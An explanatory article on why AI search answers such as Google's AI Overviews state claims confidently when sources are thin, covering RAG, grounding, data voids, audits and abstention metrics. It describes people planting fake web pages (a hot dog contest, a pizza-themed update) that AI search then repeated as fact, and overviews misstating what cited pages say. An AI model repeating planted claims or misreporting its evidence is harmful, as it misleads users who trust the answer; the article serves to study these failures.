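# Why AI search answers guess when sources are thin, and how systems can abstain

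## How a search-based AI answer is made, and what counts as grounded

An AI search product answers a typed question in prose, using pages it finds on the web. Examples include Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above the ordinary search results), Perplexity, and ChatGPT with search. All of them use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a design named after the 2020 paper *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Software fetches documents that match the question and gives them, along with the question, to a language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model then writes the answer.

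These products often answer even when the web has little reliable material on the question. The answer may then rest on a weak page, on what the model learned in training, or on nothing. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) attributes some poor results to unusual searches for which few good pages exist. A rival explanation is that the generator, the model that writes the answer, may fail to detect that its evidence is insufficient. Following one question through the system helps show how much each explanation can account for.

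### From query to displayed answer

Suppose someone asks when the ferry stopped running at Harnby, an invented village. The last crossing was in 1957, and the only record of it is an unscanned ledger in the county archive.

Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a help page for website owners from November 2026, describes what happens next; the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable covered it at length. The search engine begins with its index, the stored record of pages its crawlers have visited. Google's systems check that the ranked results are relevant and give the model snippets, short extracts from the pages, as the basis for the overview. The ledger never went online, so the search cannot find it. A fact that did go online can also be lost at this stage, because Google's AI features can show a page only if it is indexed and eligible for a snippet.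 The right page may also rank too low, or the snippet may leave out the sentence that matters.

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) give an example of that last loss from a RAG system they built to resemble those in industry. A document recorded that a company called Sunrise Holidays introduced an online booking platform in April 2019. The software split the document directly after that sentence, so the passage it kept began with the launch of "this user-friendly platform". When asked what the platform was, the model replied that the text did not specify it, which was a fair reading of the passage it had.

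The model may also run related searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra queries might include "best herbicides for lawns". For the Harnby question, they might cover the village's history and nearby bridges. Suppose these searches return a walking guide which mentions that the ferry took only foot passengers, a page of house prices, and a county page on the road bridge, which opened in 1962. All three pages are about Harnby, but none gives the year the ferry stopped, so the model may give the year the bridge opened instead.

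In the next step, which Google calls grounding and corroboration, the model writes the response from the results it has, then cites and links to pages that support it. The model can introduce errors here even if it received every passage intact. For example, it may attach the bridge's date, 1962, to the ferry. By Google's description, the model adds links after it writes the response, so a linked page supports the statement but may not be the page the model drew on.

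In the last step, after some automated checks, Google chooses which links to display. It weighs relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources, so the reader sees only a selection. The reader also can't tell from the ordinary results below the overview what the model had to work with. In an audit of trending searches in spring 2026, described by WashU (2026), 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were missing from the first page of results for the same search.

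### Why an answer comes out even when nothing useful went in

The model draws on both the retrieved passages and what it learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* calls these non-parametric and parametric memory. Non-parametric memory consists of documents that people can inspect and replace, while parametric memory is stored in the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from training alone, is uneven. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) links a model's recall of a fact to the popularity of its subject, so a model is likely to recall little about a defunct village ferry.

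A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes

P(next token | question, passages, text so far)

for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks from among the likely ones. These probabilities always add up to one, whatever the passages contain. So after the words "The Harnby ferry stopped running in", some year comes out on top whether or not any passage mentions a year. The question calls for a date, and a model that has met many accounts of closed ferries has material for a plausible one. "I could not find this" is a possible continuation as well, but it has to beat the confident sentence, and a pile of useless passages does not guarantee that it will.

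Google advises publishers that generative models "don't retrieve facts, but predict a likely sequence of words", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*. Retrieval gives the model different input, but the model still predicts words in the same way. Sometimes the new input makes the answer worse. When asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on, the system that Leung and colleagues built answered "The New York Stock Exchange", although the correct response was that it could not tell. Some irrelevant but highly ranked passages had mentioned New York.

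### Grounded claims and true claims

A claim is grounded when the retrieved or cited pages support it. Whether it is true is a separate matter. Suppose that the search on Harnby also turns up a walker's blog whose author puts the last crossing in 1961, four years too late. Four answers are then possible:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the pages** | "The ferry took foot passengers only." The walking guide has this right. | "The ferry stopped in 1961." The model copied the blogger's mistake. |
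| **Not supported by the pages** | "The ferry stopped in 1957." No retrieved page gives this year, but it matches the ledger. | "The ferry stopped in 1948, after a flood." No page mentions a flood, and there was none. |

The 1961 answer would pass any check against its source but would mislead readers. The 1957 answer is correct, perhaps by luck, but readers can't confirm it from the linked pages. Only the 1948 answer is a fabrication, a claim presented as fact that neither the pages nor any other evidence supports.

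Researchers often use "hallucination" in more than one sense. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for AI-written summaries, distinguishes "nonfactual" from "unfaithful" and uses the second sense. Under that definition, a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination if the source passage says water has a smell, even though the summary is true. *HalluLens* (2025) defines hallucination relative to the user's input and the training data, so a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes an answer that is essentially right but adds a true detail missing from a short reference text. A test of faithfulness marks this answer as a hallucination, while a test of factual correctness passes it. The choice of definition therefore affects published error rates, and two audits could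 score the same product differently even if they agree about everything it wrote.

Google uses "grounding" both as another name for RAG and for a check that the model's source material and the linked pages support each claim. Neither meaning includes checking whether the pages are accurate. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), which set out a standard for judging whether a source supports a statement, explicitly leaves factuality aside and calls for a separate assessment of source quality.

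### Relevant pages and sufficient ones

We can check whether a claim is grounded only after the model writes it, but we can check beforehand whether the retrieved context, the passages the model receives with the question, would allow an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in that context. "Plausible" here means an answer of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks for someone's birthplace.

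Relevance is a much weaker property than sufficiency. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error code is supposedly named after. A passage explaining that a 404 error appears when a server cannot find a page is relevant, but it is insufficient because it doesn't name the laboratory. The three Harnby pages are also relevant but insufficient.

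If the walker's blog is added, the Harnby context becomes sufficient, with 1961 as the plausible answer. Joren and colleagues intended the definition to work this way. A working product has no list of correct answers to check against, so a test of its evidence can use only the question and the passages. This also distinguishes sufficiency from entailment, the relation in which a text implies a given statement, because testing for entailment requires already having an answer.

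The definition also excludes passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, so a second blog with a different year would make the Harnby context insufficient again unless something in the passages resolved the conflict. Any connections needed for the answer must be in the text. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country he lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about his train from Paris to Marseille would establish that he lives in France.

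A model can still answer correctly when the context is insufficient. It has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question, and its parametric knowledge may fill the gap. For example, the passages may list a film's actresses, and the model's parametric knowledge may include which of them appeared in a certain television series. Joren and colleagues found enough such cases that a system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers.

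### Data voids

Context may be insufficient because the pipeline missed a good page or because no good page exists. In *Data Voids* (2018), Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing and the researcher danah boyd called the second case a "data void", using the term for searches where the available relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Their plainest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page consisted mostly of automatically generated entries from weather, property and directory services that make a page for every town in the country. With so little competition, anyone who wrote a new page about the town and did a little search optimisation could have reached the first page.

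Golebiewski and boyd worried mainly about manipulators who exploit such gaps, but their explanation of why the gaps matter is more general. A search engine returns poor material when little good material is available. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd credits Golebiewski with the term "data void" and recalls that search engines of the time never displayed "there is not enough information here". Their designers had built them to return something. A list of ten thin results at least looked thin, but a language model can turn the same pages into a fluent paragraph.

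The Harnby ferry example is a data void by construction. Its one good record is offline, so better ranking would not have found the date. A generator that detected the gap could still have reported it, so a data void cannot by itself explain a confident wrong answer.

### Three ways to go wrong at the writing stage

Leung and colleagues sorted the errors of RAG systems into sixteen types and assigned each type to a stage: splitting documents into passages, retrieving them, reranking them, or generating the answer. Three of the generation errors are easy to confuse.

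Abstention failure means that the model answered incorrectly when it should have declined to answer. When asked how much a company called Green Fields raised through large-scale financing in December 2018, the model replied that it had raised nothing. The passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model treated this as evidence that there had been none. In cases of fabricated content, the documents do contain the answer, but the model makes up a different one. When asked for the past medical history of a patient, K. Mendoza, it answered Parkinson's disease, although he had been generally healthy before his symptoms began. Parametric overreliance means that the model relied too heavily on what it learned in training. When asked for a firm's total liabilities at the end of 2019, it used its general knowledge of finance to combine an acquisition, a financing round and other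 sums into a total of $85 million, although the documents did not support any figure.

The types can overlap. The $85 million reply, for example, is also an abstention failure, because the model should have declined to answer. An automatic classifier found 832 errors in answers to 3,108 English questions. It labelled 229 of them missed retrieval, 34 fabricated content, 6 abstention failure and 4 parametric overreliance. Leung and colleagues infer that retrieval and chunking problems may deserve more attention than fabrication does.

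The counts support that inference less strongly than they appear to, at least for web search. The classifier agreed with human annotators on the error type only 40.3% of the time. It also attributes an error to the generator only if the passages contained enough of the needed information; otherwise it assigns the error to an earlier stage. The Retail Emporium answer therefore counts as a reranking error, even though the model named an exchange without evidence for one. The scheme also excludes faults in the document collection, where providers have located much of the trouble. It provides useful terms for describing errors, but its totals can't be used to determine how much of the problem comes from the web and how much from the generator.

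### What declining looks like, and how to count it

Abstention is declining to answer, in whole or in part, because the evidence is inadequate. A search product can abstain by showing ordinary links without an AI answer, or by replying "I don't know". It can also give a partial answer. If a user asks about a ferry's history, for example, it can say that the ferry took foot passengers only but that no page gives the date it closed. Or it can give an uncertain answer and label it as such, saying that the ferry probably stopped around the time the bridge opened in 1962, though no source confirms this.

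Some of these forms are harder to detect than others. A missing overview may have nothing to do with thin evidence, because the wording of a search also makes a large difference. WashU reports that overviews appeared for nearly 65% of searches worded as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Partial answers are hard to score. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, notes that existing automated statistical methods concentrate on full abstention, and suggests a weighted score for responses that partly answer and partly abstain. An answer with a stated doubt still makes a claim, and many scoring schemes would count it as an answer.

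For full abstention the arithmetic is simple. Here are invented results for a system that received 100 questions:

| Evidence available to the system | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 45 | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Insufficient | 6 | 14 | 20 | 40 |
| All questions | 51 | 19 | 30 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answered, which was 70 out of 100, or 70%. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that were correct, which was 51 out of 70, or about 73%. Over-abstention is declining a question that the evidence answers, which happened on 10 of 60 such questions, or about 17%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the over-abstention rate with the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Here, the system abstained on 20 of 40 such questions, or 50%.

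A system can inflate its selective accuracy by declining more questions. If the same system declined all 40 questions with insufficient evidence, its selective accuracy would rise to 90% (45 out of 50), but its coverage would fall to 50% and it would give six fewer correct answers. A system that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 99 would score 100%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) criticises earlier work for reporting accuracy on answered questions alone, which leaves out how many questions the system declined. A fair comparison uses the same coverage for both systems. If one system is 73% accurate on 70 answers and another is 90% accurate on 50, the first should withhold its 20 least confident answers before its mistakes are counted again.

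## Reported cases in which thin or false sources became confident answers

### Rocks, glue and Google's explanation

In May 2024, shortly after Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, people began sharing its reply to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" According to one version, which Gruber (2024) copied onto his blog, geologists at UC Berkeley recommended eating at least one small rock per day for the minerals and vitamins. In the same overview, some people were said to advise against eating pebbles regularly because they can get stuck in the large intestine.

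The advice began as a joke in The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. ResFrac, a geological software company, reposted part of the article in 2021 because the photo showed a geophysicist who advises the firm. It explains this in a note to "our AI visitors" that it added to the repost, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021). The reposted text suggests hiding rocks in ice cream, mentions people who went to hospital after trying to eat boulders, and links to the original. The Journal (2024) recorded another version of the overview that cited ResFrac and repeated the advice of the article's fictional doctor.

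Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on Google's blog that hardly anyone had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and that few web pages considered it seriously. The result was a data void with satire in it, and the overview "faithfully linked" to one of the only sites that addressed the question. She added that overviews generally don't "hallucinate" because they show only information that top web results support. Their errors, she wrote, usually come from misreading the query, misreading the language of a page, or a shortage of good information.

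This is correct but incomplete for the rocks answer. The advice was grounded and false, like the walker's date for the Harnby ferry. Checking for sufficient context might not have stopped it either, since the ResFrac page gives a definite answer to the question. The system needed some way to recognise a joke. But the warning about the large intestine must have come from another page or the model's parametric knowledge. So the system had material that contradicted the joke, but it signalled doubt poorly by presenting the conflict as a difference of opinion and putting the geologists first.

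Reid's account does not explain why one satirical page was enough to trigger an overview. According to One Foot Tsunami's *Warning* (2024), ordinary Google results surfaced the same nonsense, but readers could see more clearly where it came from. Google partly conceded that the overview should not have appeared. Its repairs included better detection of nonsensical queries "that shouldn't show an AI Overview" and limits on satire and user-generated content. Google made all of these changes to its own product, and none required anyone to publish a serious page about eating rocks.

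Data voids don't explain other errors from the same weeks. When someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza", the overview suggested adding an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. Gruber traced this to a Reddit comment. The comment was a joke, and the system used it even though the web has plenty of serious advice about pizza. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong*, the search researcher Chirag Shah blamed retrieval, but added that relevant material is not necessarily right and "the generation part of the process doesn't question that".

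An overview called Barack Obama a Muslim, reversing the meaning of its source. Domus' *How's Google's AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024) traces the error to an accurate academic paper that debunked the claim but had a question as its title: *Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?* Reid acknowledged "a small number" of misreadings like this.

In some cases, the claim seems to have had no source at all. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a search its reporters ran for the meaning of "milk the thunder", a made-up idiom. The overview cited an article on odd English phrases that never mentioned it. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* reports that a search for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, returned the phone number of the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's husband. His number appeared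 nowhere else on the internet, so Mitchell concluded that Google's AI had made up the police number.

### The hot dog champion

The rocks page reached Google by accident, but in early 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested whether he could produce the same effect on purpose. He describes the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article reported a contest in South Dakota that never took place and ranked him first, ahead of some real reporters who had agreed to take part and some invented ones. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact.

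No reliable page on the subject existed because the subject was made up. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that the search trend for the topic was a flat line. Google likewise told the BBC that data voids can lead to lower-quality results, and said it was "working to stop AI Overviews showing up in these cases", in a reply that the search consultant Lily Ray quotes in *The AI Slop Loop* (2026). Google had given nearly the same explanation for the rocks answer two years earlier, but this time it described the appearance of an answer as a fault to fix.

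Germain also reported that his page did not fool Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. This is weak evidence about how the model handles false sources, because Claude may never have retrieved the page. A proper comparison would give each model the same passages.

A second hoax, about traffic police who excelled at hula-hooping, still worked when Scientific American's host tried it during the interview. The overview named a Portland sergeant who directed traffic with hoops and a Miami officer who kept three hoops spinning, both of whom Germain had invented.

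Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the hot dog title from Germain with a fake article of her own, but failed. One of the chatbots (Germain couldn't remember which) still named him as champion. He suspects that coverage of his hoax had strengthened his claim to the title, including his own BBC article, which repeated the ranking in order to say it was false. If so, the system treated a reliable page as support for the false ranking, which means a correction can fill a data void only if the system recognizes it as a correction.

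In a conversation with the economist Paul Krugman, the columnist Margaret Sullivan mistakenly said that the newspaper owner Patrick Soon-Shiong had attended Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration. Kennedy (2025) reports in *How Margaret Sullivan's erroneous slip of the tongue became (briefly) an AI-generated "fact"* that an AI Overview almost immediately answered "Yes", placed Soon-Shiong alongside Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, and cited the conversation. Sullivan published a correction. When Kennedy asked Google again, the overview answered that Soon-Shiong had not attended, explained the mistake and linked to her newsletter. This is the best case for the providers' view, since the answer improved after a better page appeared. But the first answer relied on a single passing remark and showed no sign of doubt.

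### What the spam policy covers

On 15 May 2026 Google revised its spam policies, the rules under which it can lower a site's ranking or remove it from results. The definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, puts the change in the context of the BBC's findings. However, in its change log, *Latest documentation updates*, Google describes the revision only as a clarification that the policies apply to all of Search, and PPC Land (2026) notes that it introduced no new rules.

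The policy may discourage people from planting pages for money, which is a real problem. Germain found AI answers that drew on a company's fake study of a medical product and on sponsored financial content. But the policy would not apply to ResFrac's joke or Sullivan's slip, because neither was an attempt to manipulate anyone. It also governs only what publishers do, so it doesn't require Google's system to withhold an answer that rests on one unconfirmed page.

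### The "Perspectives" update

In September 2025, Ray asked Perplexity for the latest news about search engine optimisation, the work of getting pages to rank well. The answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", a change to Google's ranking system that supposedly rewarded "deeper expertise". Ray follows these updates professionally and knew at once that the answer was wrong. Google had not named its core updates in years, and "Perspectives" was already the name of a search feature. Perplexity cited two sources, both AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs.

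Ray thinks an AI made up the update in one article, automated sites copied it, and the copies then served as citations. Every copy made the story look better supported, although no one had checked it. She found the conditions for this again in March 2026, while a genuine core update was still rolling out. Several AI-written articles claimed to list its "winners and losers" but named no sites.

This kind of copying goes back at least to the first weeks of AI Overviews. In May 2024 Gruber quoted an overview that correctly stated that gasoline won't cook spaghetti faster, then offered a recipe for spaghetti cooked with gasoline. He traced the recipe to another AI. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* stresses that the AI-written material is already "in the retrieval layer", among the pages that systems fetch. A false page can therefore affect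 an answer as soon as the search engine indexes it, without anyone training a new model on it.

Google lists its ranking updates on the Google Search Status Dashboard, so the "Perspectives" update was not a complete data void. The list shows a spam update that began in late August 2025 and ran for almost four weeks, then nothing until a core update in December. The "Perspectives" update is missing from the list, but no official page announced that it had not happened. A search for it therefore favours pages that present it as real, and the system has to detect that it is missing from the one source certain to include a real update.

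Some systems could make that comparison. In January 2026 Ray published a fake announcement of her own, claiming that Google had approved a core update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within a day, AI Overviews had found the page and presented the update as real. When asked about the pizza, it linked the detail to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also found the page and repeated the story, but added a warning that it did not match Google's formal communications.

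Ray concludes that these systems treat repetition as consensus. Her own hoax suggests that even repetition isn't necessary, because the overview confirmed her claim when her site was the only one making it. Repetition may matter more for how long an error lasts. In April 2026, about seven months after her exchange with Perplexity, she wrote that ChatGPT and Google's AI products were still confidently describing the "Perspectives" update, despite her public debunking. She adds that when she questioned a model further, its answers seemed to recognize that the update was not real, which suggests that the model could have expressed doubt in its first answer.

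### A real company with an invented business

In July 2026 ProPublica described Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a company incorporated by a Texas businessman its reporters were investigating. The company's website claimed more than 850 employees and storage for 28 million barrels of oil across six hubs around the world. The site was convincing enough that the reporters, who had spent weeks studying the businessman, briefly feared they had missed a multinational.

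The company existed as a legal entity, but everything on the website appeared to be fictional. The reporters found no trace of its executives elsewhere. Its Texas phone numbers didn't work, and other sites listed them for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The page's source code contained a message from an AI website builder inviting the user to request an unfinished feature "in your next prompt". Nobody has established who made the site or why, and a lawyer for the businessman's refinery firm denied any connection with it.

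When the reporters searched for the company's name, Google's AI Overview presented the business as genuine. When they searched for an award that the website claimed to have won, the overview listed the company among "recent notable recipients" and praised its rapid expansion. The second answer is more worrying because the search terms named only a magazine and an award, so someone with no interest in the company could have come away believing it was real.

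ProPublica reports no sign of doubt in either overview. Google replied that for uncommon searches like these "there might not be high quality information published", which seems to be true. The corporate registry could show that the company existed, but no page showed that it had no hubs or staff. The reporters found this out by calling the numbers and looking for outside confirmation of the executives. A search system cannot easily make such calls, but it could have noted that the only evidence that the company had 850 people was its own website.

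### What individual cases can establish

Screenshots alone are poor evidence. Reid wrote that a "very large number" of those circulating in 2024 were fakes, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant, and that Google had never shown those overviews. The rocks case is better supported because Google confirmed the answer and ResFrac confirmed its part. Germain and Ray wrote their false pages themselves, so they knew where the claims started. Cases documented this well prove that a failure can happen and show how a claim got from a page to an answer.

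Repeating a search later is not a reliable way to check a reported answer. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reported that the rocks advice had already disappeared, and when Fortune (2024) tried searches about pizza, cheese and glue that June, no overview appeared. Google told Android Authority that it could not reproduce some of the examples, which could mean that they were fake or that the product had changed since. Publicity also changes the web, as Notopoulos found when she tried to beat a hoax that the BBC had already covered.

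These cases don't establish a failure rate. Google reported that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but that figure counts harmful or obscene material, not ordinary factual errors. The cases are also a skewed sample. People share absurd answers and ignore correct ones, and Germain chose a question that nobody else was asking, so the cases exaggerate how often a typical search goes wrong. But plausible errors are easy to miss. Ray noticed the false update because she works in the field, and ProPublica's reporters had already spent weeks on the man behind the company. Most people who get a wrong answer about an unfamiliar business have no reason to question it, so those errors go uncounted unless an auditor picks the questions in advance and checks every reply.

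## Audits of AI search products in use

### The Washington University audit

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 to find out how often Google's overviews go beyond their sources. Their paper, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, is the Washington University study behind the earlier figures on when overviews appear. They took their queries from Google Trends, Google's public record of searches that are gaining popularity, and more than half were about sport. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of the searches, or 13.7%.

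A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split each overview into single factual claims. It compared every claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim. | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | 84.6% |
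| Vague | The pages support the claim only in broader terms. | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. The pages gave that time for 2025 and a typical length. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages contradict each other. | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024. One page had 2023. | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim. | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. The page described a flyby. | 2.7% |
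| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim. | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival. | 7.0% |

The last three labels cover 11.0% of the claims. In the median overview, the cited pages supported 93% of the claims. They supported every claim in 41.9% of overviews and no claims in 64 overviews.

Two annotators checked the model's work by hand and agreed with its label on 98 of 100 claims. The model was too lenient on the other two. The step that split overviews into claims missed about one fact in six in a sample of 100 overviews, so the overviews asserted more than the 98,020 claims that the team checked.

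The 11.0% rate is probably too high, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They did not collect text from Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, so a claim taken from a Reddit thread could count as omitted. If such sites supported every omitted or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Pages about weather forecasts and school closures caused another problem, because they often changed after Google wrote the overview and before the team fetched them. Only 48% of claims passed the check in the climate category, where most searches were about weather. Xu and colleagues treat 5.3% as a floor, but it probably still includes some of these weather claims.

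NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) includes Google's reply that overviews sometimes draw on several pages, and that its system runs related searches in the background and combines the results. The audit had already allowed for several pages by comparing each claim with everything the overview cited. Google's use of uncited pages could explain some of the claims that the cited pages omitted, but readers would have no way to find those uncited pages.

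### Source quality and unsupported claims

Xu and colleagues found that the source quality of overviews and the support for their claims were largely independent. This suggests that weak pages were not the main cause of the unsupported claims, since overviews that cite weaker sites would then contain more of them.

The team rated sites from 0 to 1 on a published scale that combines expert and crowd judgements of news sites. Reuters scores 1 and Facebook about 0.41. The cited sites averaged 0.77 for science overviews and 0.63 for technology overviews. Yet the cited pages supported 91.8% of the science claims and 89.4% of the technology claims, excluding technology searches for live information.

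The cited sites were also rated fairly well overall, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results of the same searches. That lead shrank to 0.008 when the team kept only sites that a second rating scale also covered, so it may come mostly from the overviews citing less social media. Still, there is no evidence here that Google's model lacked decent pages.

Replacing every mediocre web page with a better one would probably have removed few of the unsupported claims, so poor web content doesn't seem to be the main cause. Trending searches also rarely run into a data void, because news sites cover the same subjects. It seems that, despite plenty of available material, the generator added claims of its own or the linking step failed to cite the pages that claims came from.

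But the finding doesn't rule out web pages as a source of errors either, because the audit measured whether sources supported the claims, not whether the claims were true. An overview that accurately repeated the joke about eating rocks would have been labeled "clear". The 11.0% therefore leaves out the kind of error Google's 2024 explanation addressed, and the 89% that passed may include many false claims. The results by topic also slightly favor Google's explanation. Support was highest in health (94.8%), politics and science, and Xu and colleagues note that the differences between topics follow the availability of authoritative text.

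### Harder questions about health

That high score for health came from only 74 overviews on trending topics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower score on harder questions. The team sent Google 3,611 questions, averaging 44 words each, from 16 to 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with grading criteria written by physicians.

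HallOumi, a model trained to check claims against documents, found support for 47.1% of the statements that came with a readable citation. Human coders judged more statements to be supported in a sample of 100, and correcting for this difference raises the estimate to 56.7%, with a confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Of all the statements, 20.8% made factual claims without a citation.

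Longer and harder questions probably explain part of the gap between the two audits, since support also fell in this audit as questions became more complex. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the overview cited, counted vague support as support, and used a different model as the judge, so the figures of 94.8% and 56.7% don't measure the same thing.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, and 89% of the points they lost were for missing content. But when the criteria named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made at least one such claim.

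Well-supported overviews were no more accurate than poorly supported ones. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest, earning 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness compared with 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus. Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may answer mostly from what it learned in training. Google's system may also write the answer first and then look for citations that fit it, which is close to how Google's help page describes the process. If either of the last two explanations is right, better web pages would improve the links more than the answers.

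Whatever caused the errors, Google's index held at least some better sources on these questions than the ones its overviews cited. Ordinary results for the same searches included more academic health systems and government health services, while the overviews cited more commercial publishers such as WebMD. The ordinary results also scored higher on four of six measures of credibility, though the differences were small.

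### The Oumi analysis

Auditors can use questions with known answers to check whether an AI search answer is true, as well as whether its sources support it. The start-up Oumi ran such a test on Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times, in October 2025 and again in February 2026. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, the test covered 4,326 searches. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after the change to Gemini 3.

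The links got worse over the same period. The Times reports that the share of correct answers that were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked sites did not completely support them, rose from 37% to 56%. In Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), these percentages are shares of all answers, not just correct ones, to the 158 questions for which Oumi could get usable overviews and citations in both rounds. As shares of the correct answers, they are about 42% and 60%. The rise amounts to about 30 questions, a large change in a small sample.

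Oumi also checked 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews and found that 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. A single unsupported side detail was enough for an overview to fail the support check, so the share of individual claims that were supported was higher, at 67%. Oumi compared the claims with the text fragments that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the full pages. A claim supported elsewhere on the page could therefore fail Oumi's check and pass theirs.

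Some of the wrong answers linked to the right page. When Oumi asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview said there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's website, which listed him among 165 inductees. That was a false statement about the evidence, although it resembled a cautious answer. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar error about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found the right tourism website, but the overview named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

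The sources were more at fault when the overview was asked when Bob Marley's house became a museum. It answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. It cited a Facebook post with no date, a travel blog with an inexact one, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Conflicting pages like these are not sufficient context, but the overview picked one year and did not mention the other.

Across the whole test, overviews cited Facebook in 5% of accurate answers and 7% of inaccurate ones. Knowing that an answer cited this weak source would therefore barely help a reader judge whether it was accurate.

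Google's spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. In a longer statement to The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026), Google also objected to using one AI to grade another.

The errors in SimpleQA probably make little difference. Webb notes that Google has its own corrected version of the benchmark, with about a quarter of the questions, and that Gemini models score within about 3% of their usual result on it. Google's objection that the benchmark doesn't reflect what people search for is stronger. The Decoder explains that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so 9% is not an error rate for everyday searches. The objection to AI grading matters most for the results on source support, where Oumi checked only 25 accurate overviews by hand. None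 of these objections accounts for the Yo-Yo Ma answer, which anyone could check against the page.

Google has since changed the model again. Southern (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, that Gemini 4 Hydrogen now runs AI Mode, Google's conversational search, by default. It also answers the hardest questions in AI Overviews. All the audit figures here predate that change. The new model may not have improved everything, since Oumi found that Gemini 3 gave more correct answers than Gemini 2 but supported them less well.

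### How often the products decline

Audits of AI Overviews rarely measure abstention, and Oumi's method hid it because the software waited a minute and tried again whenever a search produced no overview. In the Washington University audit, Google showed an overview for 7.5% of searches about politics and 46.1% of those about hobbies and leisure, which suggests that it withholds overviews on some topics whether or not the evidence is thin.

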